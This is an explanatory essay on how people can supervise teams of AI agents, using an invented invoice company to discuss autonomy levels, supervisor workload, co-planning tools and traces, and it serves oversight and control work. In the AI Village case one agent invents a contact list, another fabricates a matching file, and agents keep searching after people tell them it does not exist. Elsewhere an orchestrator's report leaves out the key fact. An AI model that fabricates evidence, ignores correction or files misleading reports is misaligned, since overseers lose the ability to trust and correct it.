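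The survey covered 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations and 844 tasks that they performed. After considering factors such as job loss and whether they enjoyed the task, workers rated how much they wanted an agent to take it over and chose how much human involvement they preferred. AI experts separately judged what agents could do and how much human involvement each task required.

For 46.1% of the tasks, workers on balance favoured automation. Equal partnership was the most commonly preferred level of human involvement in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary.

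The experts' judgements date from the first half of 2025 and are now badly out of date, because agents have improved a great deal since. The workers' preferences may have dated less. They are useful evidence of which parts of a job people find worth doing, and a company that ignores them may end up with supervisors who don't care much about the result. But they don't settle which decisions a person ought to keep. An accounts clerk might gladly stop checking changes to suppliers' bank details, because the work is tedious and an agent could do it, yet a single mistake could lose a large sum. The survey also left out the people affected by the work, who in this example are the suppliers.

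### Sorting decisions by harm, reversibility and judgement

To choose which decisions people keep, a company can list the decisions in its workflow and ask how much harm a mistake in each would do, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and whether the decision needs human judgement.

Any assessment of harm should include harm to outsiders, such as a small supplier who can't pay wages because an invoice sat in a queue. Whether a decision can be reversed depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. A bank may be able to recall a payment within minutes but not a week later, so a company can rely on getting money back only if it has a way to discover mistakes quickly. Human judgement is necessary when the facts don't settle the answer, as with the two suppliers competing for Friday's cash, or when the decision depends on something the agents can't check.

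If a mistake would do little harm and the company can undo it, the agent can act alone. If it would do serious harm that nobody can undo, a person should decide first. Serious but reversible mistakes allow a compromise, in which the agent acts after a delay, or a person checks afterwards while there is still time to reverse the action. Where a decision calls for judgement but comes up constantly, a person can set a priority in advance. Here is how the invented company might sort some of its decisions:

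| Decision (invented example) | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Needs judgement? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a delivery record | Very small | Yes | No | Agent |
| Ask a supplier for a missing order number | Small | No, but it can send a correction | Rarely | Agent |
| Pay up to €5,000 when order and delivery agree | Small | Usually, if someone notices | No | Agent |
| Pay more than €5,000 | Large | Perhaps, for a short time | Sometimes | Supervisor |
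| Change a supplier's bank details | Large | Not once the money has gone | Yes, on whether the request is genuine | Supervisor, after calling a number already on file |
| Choose whom to pay first when cash is short | Moderate | Partly | Yes | Finance director, by setting a priority |

The company still has to turn the decisions in the table into permissions for particular agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a convenient way to do this because it treats permission and autonomy as separate settings. For example, an agent may have permission to take part in a payment without being free to release one. At autonomy level A0, the agent only observes. At A1 it may analyse and propose, but can't itself cause anything consequential. At A2 it acts after a person's approval or an equivalent outside confirmation. At A3 it acts alone within set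 bounds, and at A4 it may also delegate limited authority to other agents.

| Agent (invented example) | What it may do, and at what level |
|---|---|
| Intake | Propose which supplier an invoice belongs to (A1) |
| Matching | Report differences between invoice, order and delivery (A1) |
| Supplier correspondence | Ask for missing details (A3); pass on a request to change bank details (A1) |
| Payments | Release up to €5,000 on a full match (A3); release more after approval (A2) |
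| Orchestrator | Assign work within the other agents' limits, without raising them (A4) |

One agent can have different levels for different actions, which a single autonomy rating would conceal. The "equivalent" confirmation at A2 needs checking because, like Feng and colleagues' non-human user, it may not involve a person. If the company wants a person to approve large payments, the list has to require a person's approval.

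The company shouldn't rely on the agents to recognise which of their actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list recognising such actions among the unsolved problems for agents that seek approval. The invented company's payment software could block any payment above €5,000 that the supervisor hasn't approved, however the agent has classified it.

The list also needs revising whenever the agents change. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate because it could change how the agent behaves. The company can apply the same rule to its own list. If someone gives the intake agent a tool for editing supplier records, its entry above is no longer accurate, even though its instructions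 haven't changed.

### Why limits on each agent do not limit the group

Even an accurate list can permit something that everyone in the company would have forbidden. Suppose that staff complain about delays with new suppliers, and the company makes three small concessions:

- The intake agent may open a record for a new supplier, using the bank account printed on the first invoice.
- The correspondence agent may file an email from a department as confirmation that work was done.
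- The matching agent may create a missing order for up to €5,000 when there is a confirmation on file.

A fraudster invents a firm and sends ten invoices for €4,900 each, along with ten emails that seem to come from a department head. The intake agent opens a record, the correspondence agent files the emails, the matching agent creates the orders and finds no discrepancies, and the payments agent releases ten payments. The company loses €49,000 even though every agent stays within its limits. The rule against changing a supplier's bank details doesn't apply because the account is new.

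The permissions looked modest because the company considered each one as if the others would stay the same. It could safely let the payments agent act alone on a full match as long as a member of staff had created the order. Once the matching agent could create orders, a full match was no longer evidence that anybody had wanted the goods. The new permission therefore weakened the limit on the payments agent, even though the wording of that limit had not changed.

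Amounts can add up in the same way. If an orchestrator can start ten payment agents, each with a limit of €5,000, together they can pay out €50,000 at a time. Agents can also combine information. One may need to read every supplier's prices and another may need to write to suppliers, so together they can tell one supplier what a competitor charges.

Checking every combination of permissions isn't practical. Five agents with four permissions each have 20 in total, which makes 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the fraud above used four permissions. It is easier for the company to list the few outcomes it could not accept, such as money going to an account that no person has verified, and then work out how the agents could cause each one.

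It can then limit the outcome itself. The payment software could refuse to pay any account until a person has verified it, and cap the total that any supplier receives in a week without review. This would have stopped the fraud whichever agents had contributed to it. Separation of duties among staff works on the same principle. Such limits make honest new suppliers wait longer, and they protect only against outcomes that somebody has thought of.

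### How many agents one person can supervise

Every decision that a company reserves for a person takes some of that person's attention. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall found a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle at once, a number they called the *fan-out*.

They needed two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator must then spend with it to get it going again. While one robot runs unattended, the operator is free to deal with others, and the number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding back the first robot gives

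fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each agent can run for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the supervisor can attend to four other agents while one runs, so the fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. This is an upper limit, because giving five agents three minutes each fills every 15-minute cycle and leaves no time to think about anything else.

Real robots also spend time waiting. The operator may be busy with another robot, may need a moment to remember what this one was doing, or may not have noticed that it needs help. Mary Cummings and her colleagues added this waiting time to the interaction time:

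fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With one minute of waiting, the example becomes 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4 agents, one fewer than without the wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found much larger effects in a simulation of unmanned aircraft. Including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when operators had to step in only for exceptions, capacity was 36% lower than the formula without waiting predicts.

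The vehicles in the simulation were identical and independent, but the invented company's five invoice agents pass work to one another, which changes both quantities in the formula. The first calculation therefore doesn't show that one person can supervise all five.

The matching agent's neglect time depends on what the intake agent sends it. It might run well for 12 minutes on good data but produce useless results from the start if the intake agent has picked the wrong supplier. Interaction also takes longer, because the supervisor has to find out where a mistake began and which agents have already acted on it. If neglect time fell to six minutes and interaction time rose to six, the fan-out would be 6/6 + 1 = 2. Requests for help are also likely to arrive together. If one garbled invoice file makes three agents request help at once and each request takes the supervisor three minutes, the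 third agent waits six minutes while the payments agent is idle or continues with bad data.

Dependence between agents can also help. One correction to the intake agent may fix everything downstream, and an orchestrator that answers the other agents' routine questions lets them run longer without a person, though the supervisor then has to trust its answers. So the formula may overestimate or underestimate how many such agents one person can supervise, although the errors that take up more attention seem more dangerous to overlook.

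A company could measure how much help its agents need with the "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues suggest. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until it does. The result is the least user involvement the agent needs to succeed. If the testers ran the whole workflow this way, they would also catch some of the effects of dependence. But succeeding at the tasks doesn't guarantee human control. A workflow that pays 99% of invoices correctly with no help might pass, even if the other 1% included every fraudulent invoice.

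To estimate a supervisor's workload in an office workflow, it makes more sense to multiply the number of decisions that reach them by the average time each takes than to count agents. The company could run ten copies of the intake agent without adding any decisions for the supervisor, or add dozens by giving one agent a new permission.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The most detailed figures on people supervising agents in ordinary work come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that in August 2026 the agents that employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked.

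The ratio of agent hours to human hours depends on how the researchers counted them. Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, explains that agent hours cover sessions that employees started themselves, including any sub-agents' time. The researchers calculated human hours by multiplying the number of employees by a 40-hour week. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from a Chinese financial news site, the August figure leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, so the full ratio would be higher.

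The six-to-one ratio does not establish a fan-out of six, because it doesn't measure whether the employees had the work under control. Other figures suggest that they could not have followed it all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck.

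They also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, assuming 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the study, gives the results by department. Reading a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications and 26 in legal and policy work. In finance and accounting, the closest match to the invented company, it would take 43 hours, more than a normal working week. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168.

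These figures show that people can't supervise agents by reading everything they produce, but not that the unread work was bad. Park recounts that the researchers compared agents' code with code the same people wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often anyone deleted or reverted it. That is fairly reassuring about code, which tests can check automatically. But people revert only the faults they find, and in accounting a plausible but wrong payment may go unnoticed for months.

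Employees responded by doing more of what the study calls *meta-work*, such as writing instructions for agents, reviewing their plans and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, and Hochstein notes that it reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Some employees had set up an agent to sort requests from other agents. The requests needed sorting because the agents were poor at signalling urgency. One engineer compared them to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger.

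Meta-work takes attention too, but the study doesn't establish exactly how much. An automatic classifier sorted 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so the 22% figure is a share of what people used Claude for. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, describes it as 22% of employees' time, but the measurement doesn't support that.

The study is also limited more generally because it covers only Anthropic, which sells the product and whose employees use it far more than most people do. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, which makes it hard to tell what the agents caused. It also hasn't released the underlying data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Bot Mutiny also reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian doubted the motives behind the study and its framing, at a time when Anthropic was expected to list on the stock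 market. A month later, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reported on 66 interviews at 58 companies, where people said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. This sample is broader, but all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers.

Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. That seems to me the right question for supervisors too. An idle agent usually costs little, and a session may be waiting only because its owner has gone to lunch. But if a company treats this waiting as waste, its supervisors will feel pressure to answer requests for approval faster, and the quickest way to do that is to approve them.

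### Fitting the decisions into four hours

The invoice supervisor has four hours, but spending even 20 seconds on each of the 2,400 daily actions would take 13 hours and 20 minutes.

Now suppose the company uses the sorting above, and a typical day brings 40 invoices over €5,000 and four requests to change bank details. At four minutes each, the 44 reviews take 176 minutes. That leaves 64 minutes for looking at samples of the agents' other work and answering their questions.

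The supervisor might spend 40 of those minutes checking 20 of the remaining 360 invoices, chosen at random. If a fault affects one invoice in ten, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty invoice. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is only 18% on any given day, rising to about 63% over a five-day week. Sampling is therefore a decent way to find an agent's recurring errors, but it will probably miss a single fraud, so the supervisor has to rely on the cap on unverified accounts to catch that.

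The budget also shows how much time each new rule would take. The agenda described earlier sent 20 invoices a day to the supervisor, at six minutes each. Unless many invoices appeared on both lists, keeping that rule and adding the new reviews would take 296 minutes a day, almost an hour more than the supervisor has. The company would have to raise a threshold, find more hours for review or drop some reviews. If it does none of these, the supervisor will have to decide alone how to fit the work in, probably by reading faster.

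An average day's workload understates the work on the busiest days. If the number of large invoices doubles at the end of the month, the reviews alone will take 336 minutes. The company needs to decide before then whether a second person will help or the payments will wait until morning, and the payment software has to hold the payments until someone reviews them.

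## Planning the work together with the agents

The reviews in the supervisor's four-hour budget all come late. By the time a large payment reaches the supervisor, the agents have already chosen how to handle the invoice, and the supervisor can only approve or block the payment. A person has more influence over the work when they help plan it. In *co-planning*, a person and the agents write and revise an explicit plan together, before or during the work.

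In the invented invoice company, most invoices go through the same few steps, so an hour spent changing those steps can improve or worsen the handling of all those invoices. In one fairly large experiment, people who edited good plans made them worse.

### A plan that a person can read and edit

To correct a plan, a person needs to see it in a form that the software will also follow. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents the plan as a graph. Each node is a subtask with a description, an assigned agent, inputs and outputs. An arrow from one subtask to another means that the second uses an output of the first. The arrows never form a loop, so no subtask depends on its own output.

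The invented company's orchestrator might draft the following plan. The third column lists the arrows.

| Step (invented example) | Agent | Uses results from | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice and find the supplier | Intake | – | Amount, supplier, order number if present |
| 2. Ask the supplier for anything missing | Supplier correspondence | 1 | The supplier's reply |
| 3. Compare invoice, order and delivery | Matching | 1, 2 | A match, or a list of differences |
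| 4. Update supplier record and pay | Payments | 2, 3 | A payment |

The arrows, unlike the step names, show that step 4 uses the supplier's reply, so an email can affect where the money goes. The fraudster with the stolen mailbox exploited this.

A simpler format may be enough for simpler work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. Its plans are lists of steps in ordinary language. The designers thought a plan written as a program could express more but would be harder for users to understand.

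In either format, the reader sees only the detail that the steps include. A plan with the single step "process the invoice" would be easy to read but give the supervisor no details to correct.

### From aims to a revised plan

Magentic-UI has a close relative in Cocoa, a prototype for scientific researchers that Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) present in *Cocoa*. It puts the plan inside the document where a researcher already keeps notes and questions. With both systems, the work goes through roughly the same stages:

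1. The person states the aims and limits. If the request is unclear, Magentic-UI's orchestrator asks a question before it plans anything.
2. The software drafts a plan. Cocoa offers several, and the user picks one.
3. The person edits the draft by rewriting, adding or deleting steps. If an edit in Cocoa makes the later steps pointless, the software suggests new ones.
4. Each step gets an owner. Magentic-UI's orchestrator names an agent for every step, while Cocoa's users can switch any step between the agent and themselves.
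5. The plan runs. Magentic-UI waits until the user accepts the plan. Cocoa can run all the steps in a row, or stop after each one so that the user can correct its output before the next step uses it.
6. The person and the software revise the plan in the light of the results and continue.

Mozannar and colleagues give four reasons for planning with the agents before a run. First, an agent may work for hours on a misunderstanding that the user would have caught by glancing at the plan. Second, even when the request is clear, the user may know something about how to carry it out that the agent doesn't. For example, the agent may plan to search Amazon for a Surface laptop charger when the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one. Third, the user may be better at planning in some fields. Fourth, a user who has read the plan can watch the run less closely, as long as the agents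 keep to the plan.

### Magentic-UI and Cocoa in use

The two systems differ most in how a person comes to do part of the work.

| | Magentic-UI | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Several, under an orchestrator | One |
| Where the plan appears | Beside a live view of the agent's browser | In the user's own document |
| Who gives a step to the person | Mainly the orchestrator, after other agents have failed | The user, at any point |
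| When the plan changes | Before the run, after an obstacle, or when the user interrupts | Between any two steps |

Magentic-UI's orchestrator treats the user as one more member of the team, but it is instructed to try the other agents before asking the user. This spares the user many interruptions. It would not have helped against the invoice fraud, though, because the agents updated the bank details without difficulty and so had no reason to ask. Magentic-UI does have a separate approval mechanism for risky actions. In Cocoa, the user can claim an important step in advance, even if the agent could do it.

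Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a little human help improves Magentic-UI's performance, using a language model to play the user. They gave the system 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, code and reading files. Working alone, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks. With a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each task, it completed 51.9% and asked for help in only 10% of tasks, usually once. With a simulated user that had no notes but ran on a stronger model, it completed 42.6% and asked for help in 4.3%.

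These results are encouraging, but the agents got more help than the rate of requests suggests. The simulated user also gave feedback on plans and supplied the final answer whenever the agents had none, which happened in 18% of tasks with the well-informed user. The notes came from human-written solutions and, despite precautions, revealed some of the answers. Zou and colleagues, who favour collaboration, warn that simulated users often fail to reflect how much real people vary. Autonomous agents have also since scored higher. By July 2025, the best one on GAIA's public leaderboard scored 80% on a separate set of questions. The finding that agents do better when someone supplies information they lack probably still holds.

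Twelve real users also tried Magentic-UI, each running three tasks at once. They often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add personal preferences. Several were frustrated when the agents ignored their changes. One participant noticed an agent looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the aquarium's official site but trusted it anyway.

In the laboratory test of Cocoa, 16 researchers used Cocoa for one question from their own projects and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent for another. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the chat window. They spent 34% of the session passively reading output with Cocoa, against 54% with the chat window. But their ratings of the results' usefulness did not differ significantly. Cocoa seems to have given people more agency without making the results noticeably better,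 and whether that is worthwhile depends on why the company wanted a person involved.

Most participants in the laboratory assigned nearly everything to the agent, partly because they were curious about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and working out the core idea. Seven is a very small group, but the change makes sense. If a company asks its staff which steps they want to keep after a one-hour demonstration, it may get a different answer a week later.

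### AMBIPOM's three choices

Editing a plan can mean anything from changing a word to having a language model rewrite the whole thing. He and colleagues built a prototype called AMBIPOM to compare the options, which they sort along three axes:

- *Mode*: the person either edits the graph directly (structural) or describes the change in words for a language model, the planner, to carry out (semantic).
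- *Scope*: a change described in words applies either to the whole plan (global) or to a part that the person has selected (targeted).
- *Level*: a direct edit is either a single operation, such as adding a step or an arrow (low-level), or a combination of several, such as splitting one step into two or merging two into one (high-level).

| Kind of edit | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Semantic, global | "Make sure we never pay an invoice twice" |
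| Semantic, targeted | Select the matching step and write "compare tax numbers too" |
| Structural, low-level | Draw an arrow so that payment waits for the delivery check |
| Structural, high-level | Split a step in two, by hand or with the planner's help |

The difference in scope turns out to matter a great deal. Call the plan *P*, the selected part *S* and the person's feedback *F*. Then:

global: new plan = planner(*P*, *F*)

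targeted: new plan = planner(*S*, *F*) + the rest of *P*, unchanged

With targeted feedback, the planner receives only the selected part of the plan and a list of its required inputs and outputs. It can't damage the other steps, but it also has no information about their purpose. Manual edits bypass the planner, and the software applies them exactly.

### What 13 people did with the tools

Thirteen people from one industrial research lab, most of whom used language models constantly, each repaired plans for eight questions. A typical question was how far apart two basketball players' birthplaces are. For four questions, participants had only basic tools (global feedback and low-level edits). For the other four, they also had AMBIPOM's advanced tools (targeted feedback and high-level edits).

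The advanced tools didn't produce better plans. Plans scored 2.90 out of 3 for completeness with the basic tools and 2.81 with the advanced ones. Participants reached the right answer in 37 of 52 attempts (71.2%) with the basic tools and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the advanced ones, a gap too small to show that the advanced tools did harm. But participants reported less mental effort when they could split and merge steps instead of making every edit one at a time.

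Participants usually combined methods, describing a large change in words and then repairing the details by hand. Hand editing matched their intentions better than written feedback did, though nobody named it as their favourite method. Written feedback was easier but riskier, and one participant compared replanning everything to rolling dice. Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early to see what would fail.

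Participants checked less as the sessions went on. Early on, they recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results. Later, tired and keen to finish, they accepted answers that looked plausible. The researchers observed this decline but did not count the checks. The sessions lasted between 70 minutes and nearly three hours, and the invoice supervisor works longer, for four hours, so it would be sensible to make changes to the plan at the start of the shift and leave routine reviews until afterwards.

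### Repairing 1,150 broken plans

He and colleagues also tested how well the planner follows clear, correct instructions. They introduced errors into 200 sound plans to produce 1,150 faulty ones, then gave the planner feedback that described each repair. If they had deleted a step, for instance, the feedback asked the planner to add it back.

By design, targeted feedback left the rest of the plan untouched. Global feedback, which regenerates the whole plan, occasionally altered correct steps, though on average at least 97% of them stayed the same for every kind of repair. But global feedback gave more correct results. The researchers also ran the repaired plans for one group of questions, multi-step arithmetic. Plans repaired with global feedback gave the right answer 84.0% of the time, compared with 54.5% for targeted feedback.

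The averages conceal an enormous difference between kinds of repair:

| Repair needed (arithmetic questions) | Right answers, global feedback | Right answers, targeted feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86% | 80% |
| Merge two consecutive steps | 86% | 86% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76% | 2% |

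Targeted feedback works as well as global feedback for changing the wording inside one step and is safer for the rest of the plan, but it mostly fails for changing how steps connect. These failures are partly due to missing context. When the planner could see the whole plan but change only the selected part, its average rose to 65.7%.

Deliberately broken plans may differ from those that planners get wrong on their own, so the researchers also collected 51 faulty plans from an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Global feedback repaired about 20 of them, and targeted feedback repaired one. In this test a language model also chose which part to repair, so a person who knew where the fault was might have done better with targeted feedback.

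A newer model, GPT-5-mini, produced only five faulty plans in 200 attempts. As planners improve, people will presumably spend less time correcting outright mistakes. They will still need to change plans that are technically sound but unacceptable to them, and a planner can't always identify those plans. For example, "Update supplier record and pay" is a workable step, but a person might not accept it.

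### Splitting one step of the invoice plan

In step 4 of the hypothetical plan, if a supplier's reply contains new bank details, the payments agent records them and sends money to the new account before anyone can object. The supervisor therefore splits the step in two and adds a check between recording the details and sending the money.

| Step (invented example) | Who does it | Uses results from | Produces |
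|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Record new bank details as unconfirmed | Supplier correspondence | 2 | Proposed account |
| 5. Call the supplier on a number already on file | Supervisor | 4 | Confirmed account, or a refusal |
| 6. Pay | Payments | 3, 5 | A payment |

The edit works only if the arrows change too. Step 6 must take the account from the supervisor's check. If the payments agent can still take it from the supplier's reply, the payment may go out while the supervisor is on the phone. The new details must also stay unconfirmed until the call is over, because the agents might otherwise use them to pay another invoice from the same supplier. The plan should also state what happens after a refusal. In this case, the payment waits.

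If the bank details haven't changed, the account on file counts as confirmed and the payment goes ahead. The supervisor's budget already includes time for these calls.

In the benchmark, targeted feedback did badly at adding steps, and a check is a new step. The supervisor could instead add the check by hand, or have the planner regenerate the whole plan and then compare the new version with the old one. There are no accuracy figures for splitting a step, because the arithmetic questions didn't include any splits. Either way, an agent might not follow the plan, so the company still needs the payment software's block on unverified accounts.

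People don't reliably spot this kind of problem. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Only some of them could edit the agent's plan. In one task, a single step of the draft plan contained two actions, much like step 4 above, and the agent carried out only one. None of the participants who couldn't edit the plan got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did.

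In the three tasks where the draft plan was already perfect, editing lowered its average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Across all six tasks, editing made no significant difference to the results but increased mental demand and frustration. He and colleagues think that plausible plans misled people into trusting them. The participants were crowdworkers with half an hour and an older model, so a supervisor who knows the invoice process should do better. Still, it seems wise to edit a plan only for a specific reason. One such reason is the word "and" in the name of a step that moves money, since the step may combine actions that should be separate.

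### Whether people and agents do better together

The strongest results in favour of collaboration come from *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a shared workspace where a person and an agent can act and send messages without taking turns. In 150 sessions, 99 people used it to plan trips, analyse tables of data or write the related-work section of a research paper. Users then compared the results with what an autonomous agent had produced from the same initial request, and preferred the joint result 86% of the time for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for the research writing.

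In 65% of the collaborative sessions there were communication failures, such as an agent continuing to work without telling the user what it was doing. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the user had already answered. Agents also failed to finish more often when they worked with simulated users than when they worked alone. In travel planning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet delivered a plan 99% of the time alone and 94% of the time with a simulated user, although the plans it delivered with the user were better. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may well communicate better.

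A much larger body of evidence seems to point the other way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

On average, people and AI working together did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

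The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Adding the AI helped when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person worsened performance when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one study, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

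Those experiments are now dated, and most of them used older kinds of AI that offered a suggestion for a person to accept or reject, which is very different from planning work with several agents. But the pattern has held since generative AI arrived. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for and analyse newer studies, and by October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it will tend to lag behind the latest models.

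In the update, combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. The researchers caution that this is only an association, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to reach a conclusion.

I think the two sets of results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. In most of the older experiments, the person and the AI judged the same case and there was a right answer. In *Collaborative Gym*, the user knew things that the autonomous agent could not find out, such as what kind of holiday they wanted. The agent had only the opening request, so greater skill would not fully remove its disadvantage. People may also favour a result they helped to shape. In the Magentic-UI test, the simulated user with notes also helped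 by supplying information the agents didn't have.

If that is right, the invoice supervisor is unlikely to improve on the matching agent by adding up the same figures again. The supervisor is more useful for contributing information that isn't in the company's records, such as a promise to pay a small supplier early, or a phone call that exposes a false change of bank details. Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person, as the choice between two suppliers competing for Friday's cash showed.

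## Making the work of several agents understandable

A supervisor may know something the agents don't, such as a promise to pay a small supplier early, but can use that knowledge only after noticing where it matters. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley published what became the standard account of this ability, called situation awareness. Her account divides it into three levels (perception, understanding and foresight), each of which depends on the one before.

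| Level | Question for the invoice supervisor | A good answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is each agent doing? | The matching agent has cleared nine invoices from one supplier since 10 o'clock |
| Understanding | What does it mean for the payment run? | This supplier normally sends one a month, so something may be wrong |
| Foresight | What will happen next? | All nine are under €5,000, so the payments agent will release them without asking |

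A dashboard with a green light for each agent is little help in answering the first question, because the agents may all be running normally while they pay a fraudster.

### Five views of one payment

Suppose the invented company orders 12 chairs at €350 each, and the warehouse records that five arrived broken. The most complete record of what happens next is the *trace*, the sequence of the agents' messages, tool calls and results.

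| Time | Agent | Trace entry (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Intake | Reads the invoice: 12 chairs, €4,200 |
| 10:03 | Matching | Fetches the order: 12 chairs at €350 |
| 10:03 | Matching | Fetches the delivery record: "12 received, 5 broken, replacements promised" |
| 10:04 | Matching | Sends a message: "Full match, delivery confirmed" |
| 10:04 | Payments | Releases €4,200 |
| 10:05 | Supplier correspondence | Writes to the supplier: "Goods accepted, payment sent" |
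| 10:06 | Orchestrator | Reports: "Checked against order and delivery record, paid in full" |

The company has paid €1,750 for broken chairs and told the supplier in writing that it accepts them. Anyone who compares the third and fourth entries can see where the information about the damage was lost.

A trace can also expose a bad method behind a good result. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's figures fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered only when they reviewed its steps that it had used one fly to stand for the whole group.

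Traces take a long time to read. In an example that Passi and Singh take from another study, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes, and the invoice supervisor has only 64 minutes a day left after the required reviews. Trivial entries also take up as much space as decisive ones, and a check that an agent skipped doesn't appear. Despite these problems, most of the six popular systems for building teams of agents that *From Conversation to Orchestration* (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared gave users a stream of log entries to watch, in some cases as plain text in a terminal window.

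A *dependency view* shows which agent used which result. The plan graph already shows this for the intended work, but the supervisor also needs it for the work the agents actually did. Selecting the "full match" message would show that three other agents relied on it, so the supervisor could see that recovering the money would not correct the letter to the supplier. However, the arrows look the same whether the message is right or wrong. The view will also omit any connection through a shared file unless the software records who wrote and read it.

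Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

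A record of each claim's *provenance*, meaning where it came from, would have shown that an agent had created the file without any source. For the chairs, it would link "delivery confirmed" to the delivery record, where the supervisor could read about the damage. Provenance doesn't establish that a source is honest, or that the agent read it correctly. The fraudster's email in the earlier example came from the supplier's real address, so its provenance would have looked sound.

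A *summary* saves the most time but also omits the most information. Every statement in the orchestrator's report on the chairs is true. The matching agent fetched the delivery record, and the company paid in full. But the report omits the one fact that should have changed the payment.

*Alerts* point the supervisor to departures from the plan, such as a payment released before the matching agent has finished. They work only for departures that somebody defined in advance, and they can't reveal a fault in the plan itself. No such alert would go off for the chairs, because the agents carried out every step in the right order.

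False alarms also take up the supervisor's time. If an alert system checks all 2,400 daily actions and wrongly flags one in a hundred, it produces 24 false alarms a day. At three minutes each, they take 72 minutes, which is more than the supervisor has left.

Some of the best signals of an error come from knowing the work. Passi and Singh describe a researcher who checked an agent's analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The lines should alternate, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. The invoice supervisor could compare the total paid each day with the value of the goods the warehouse accepted. A gap of €1,750 wouldn't show that the chairs were the cause, but it would give the supervisor a reason to open the trace.

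### Checking an agent's summary against the log

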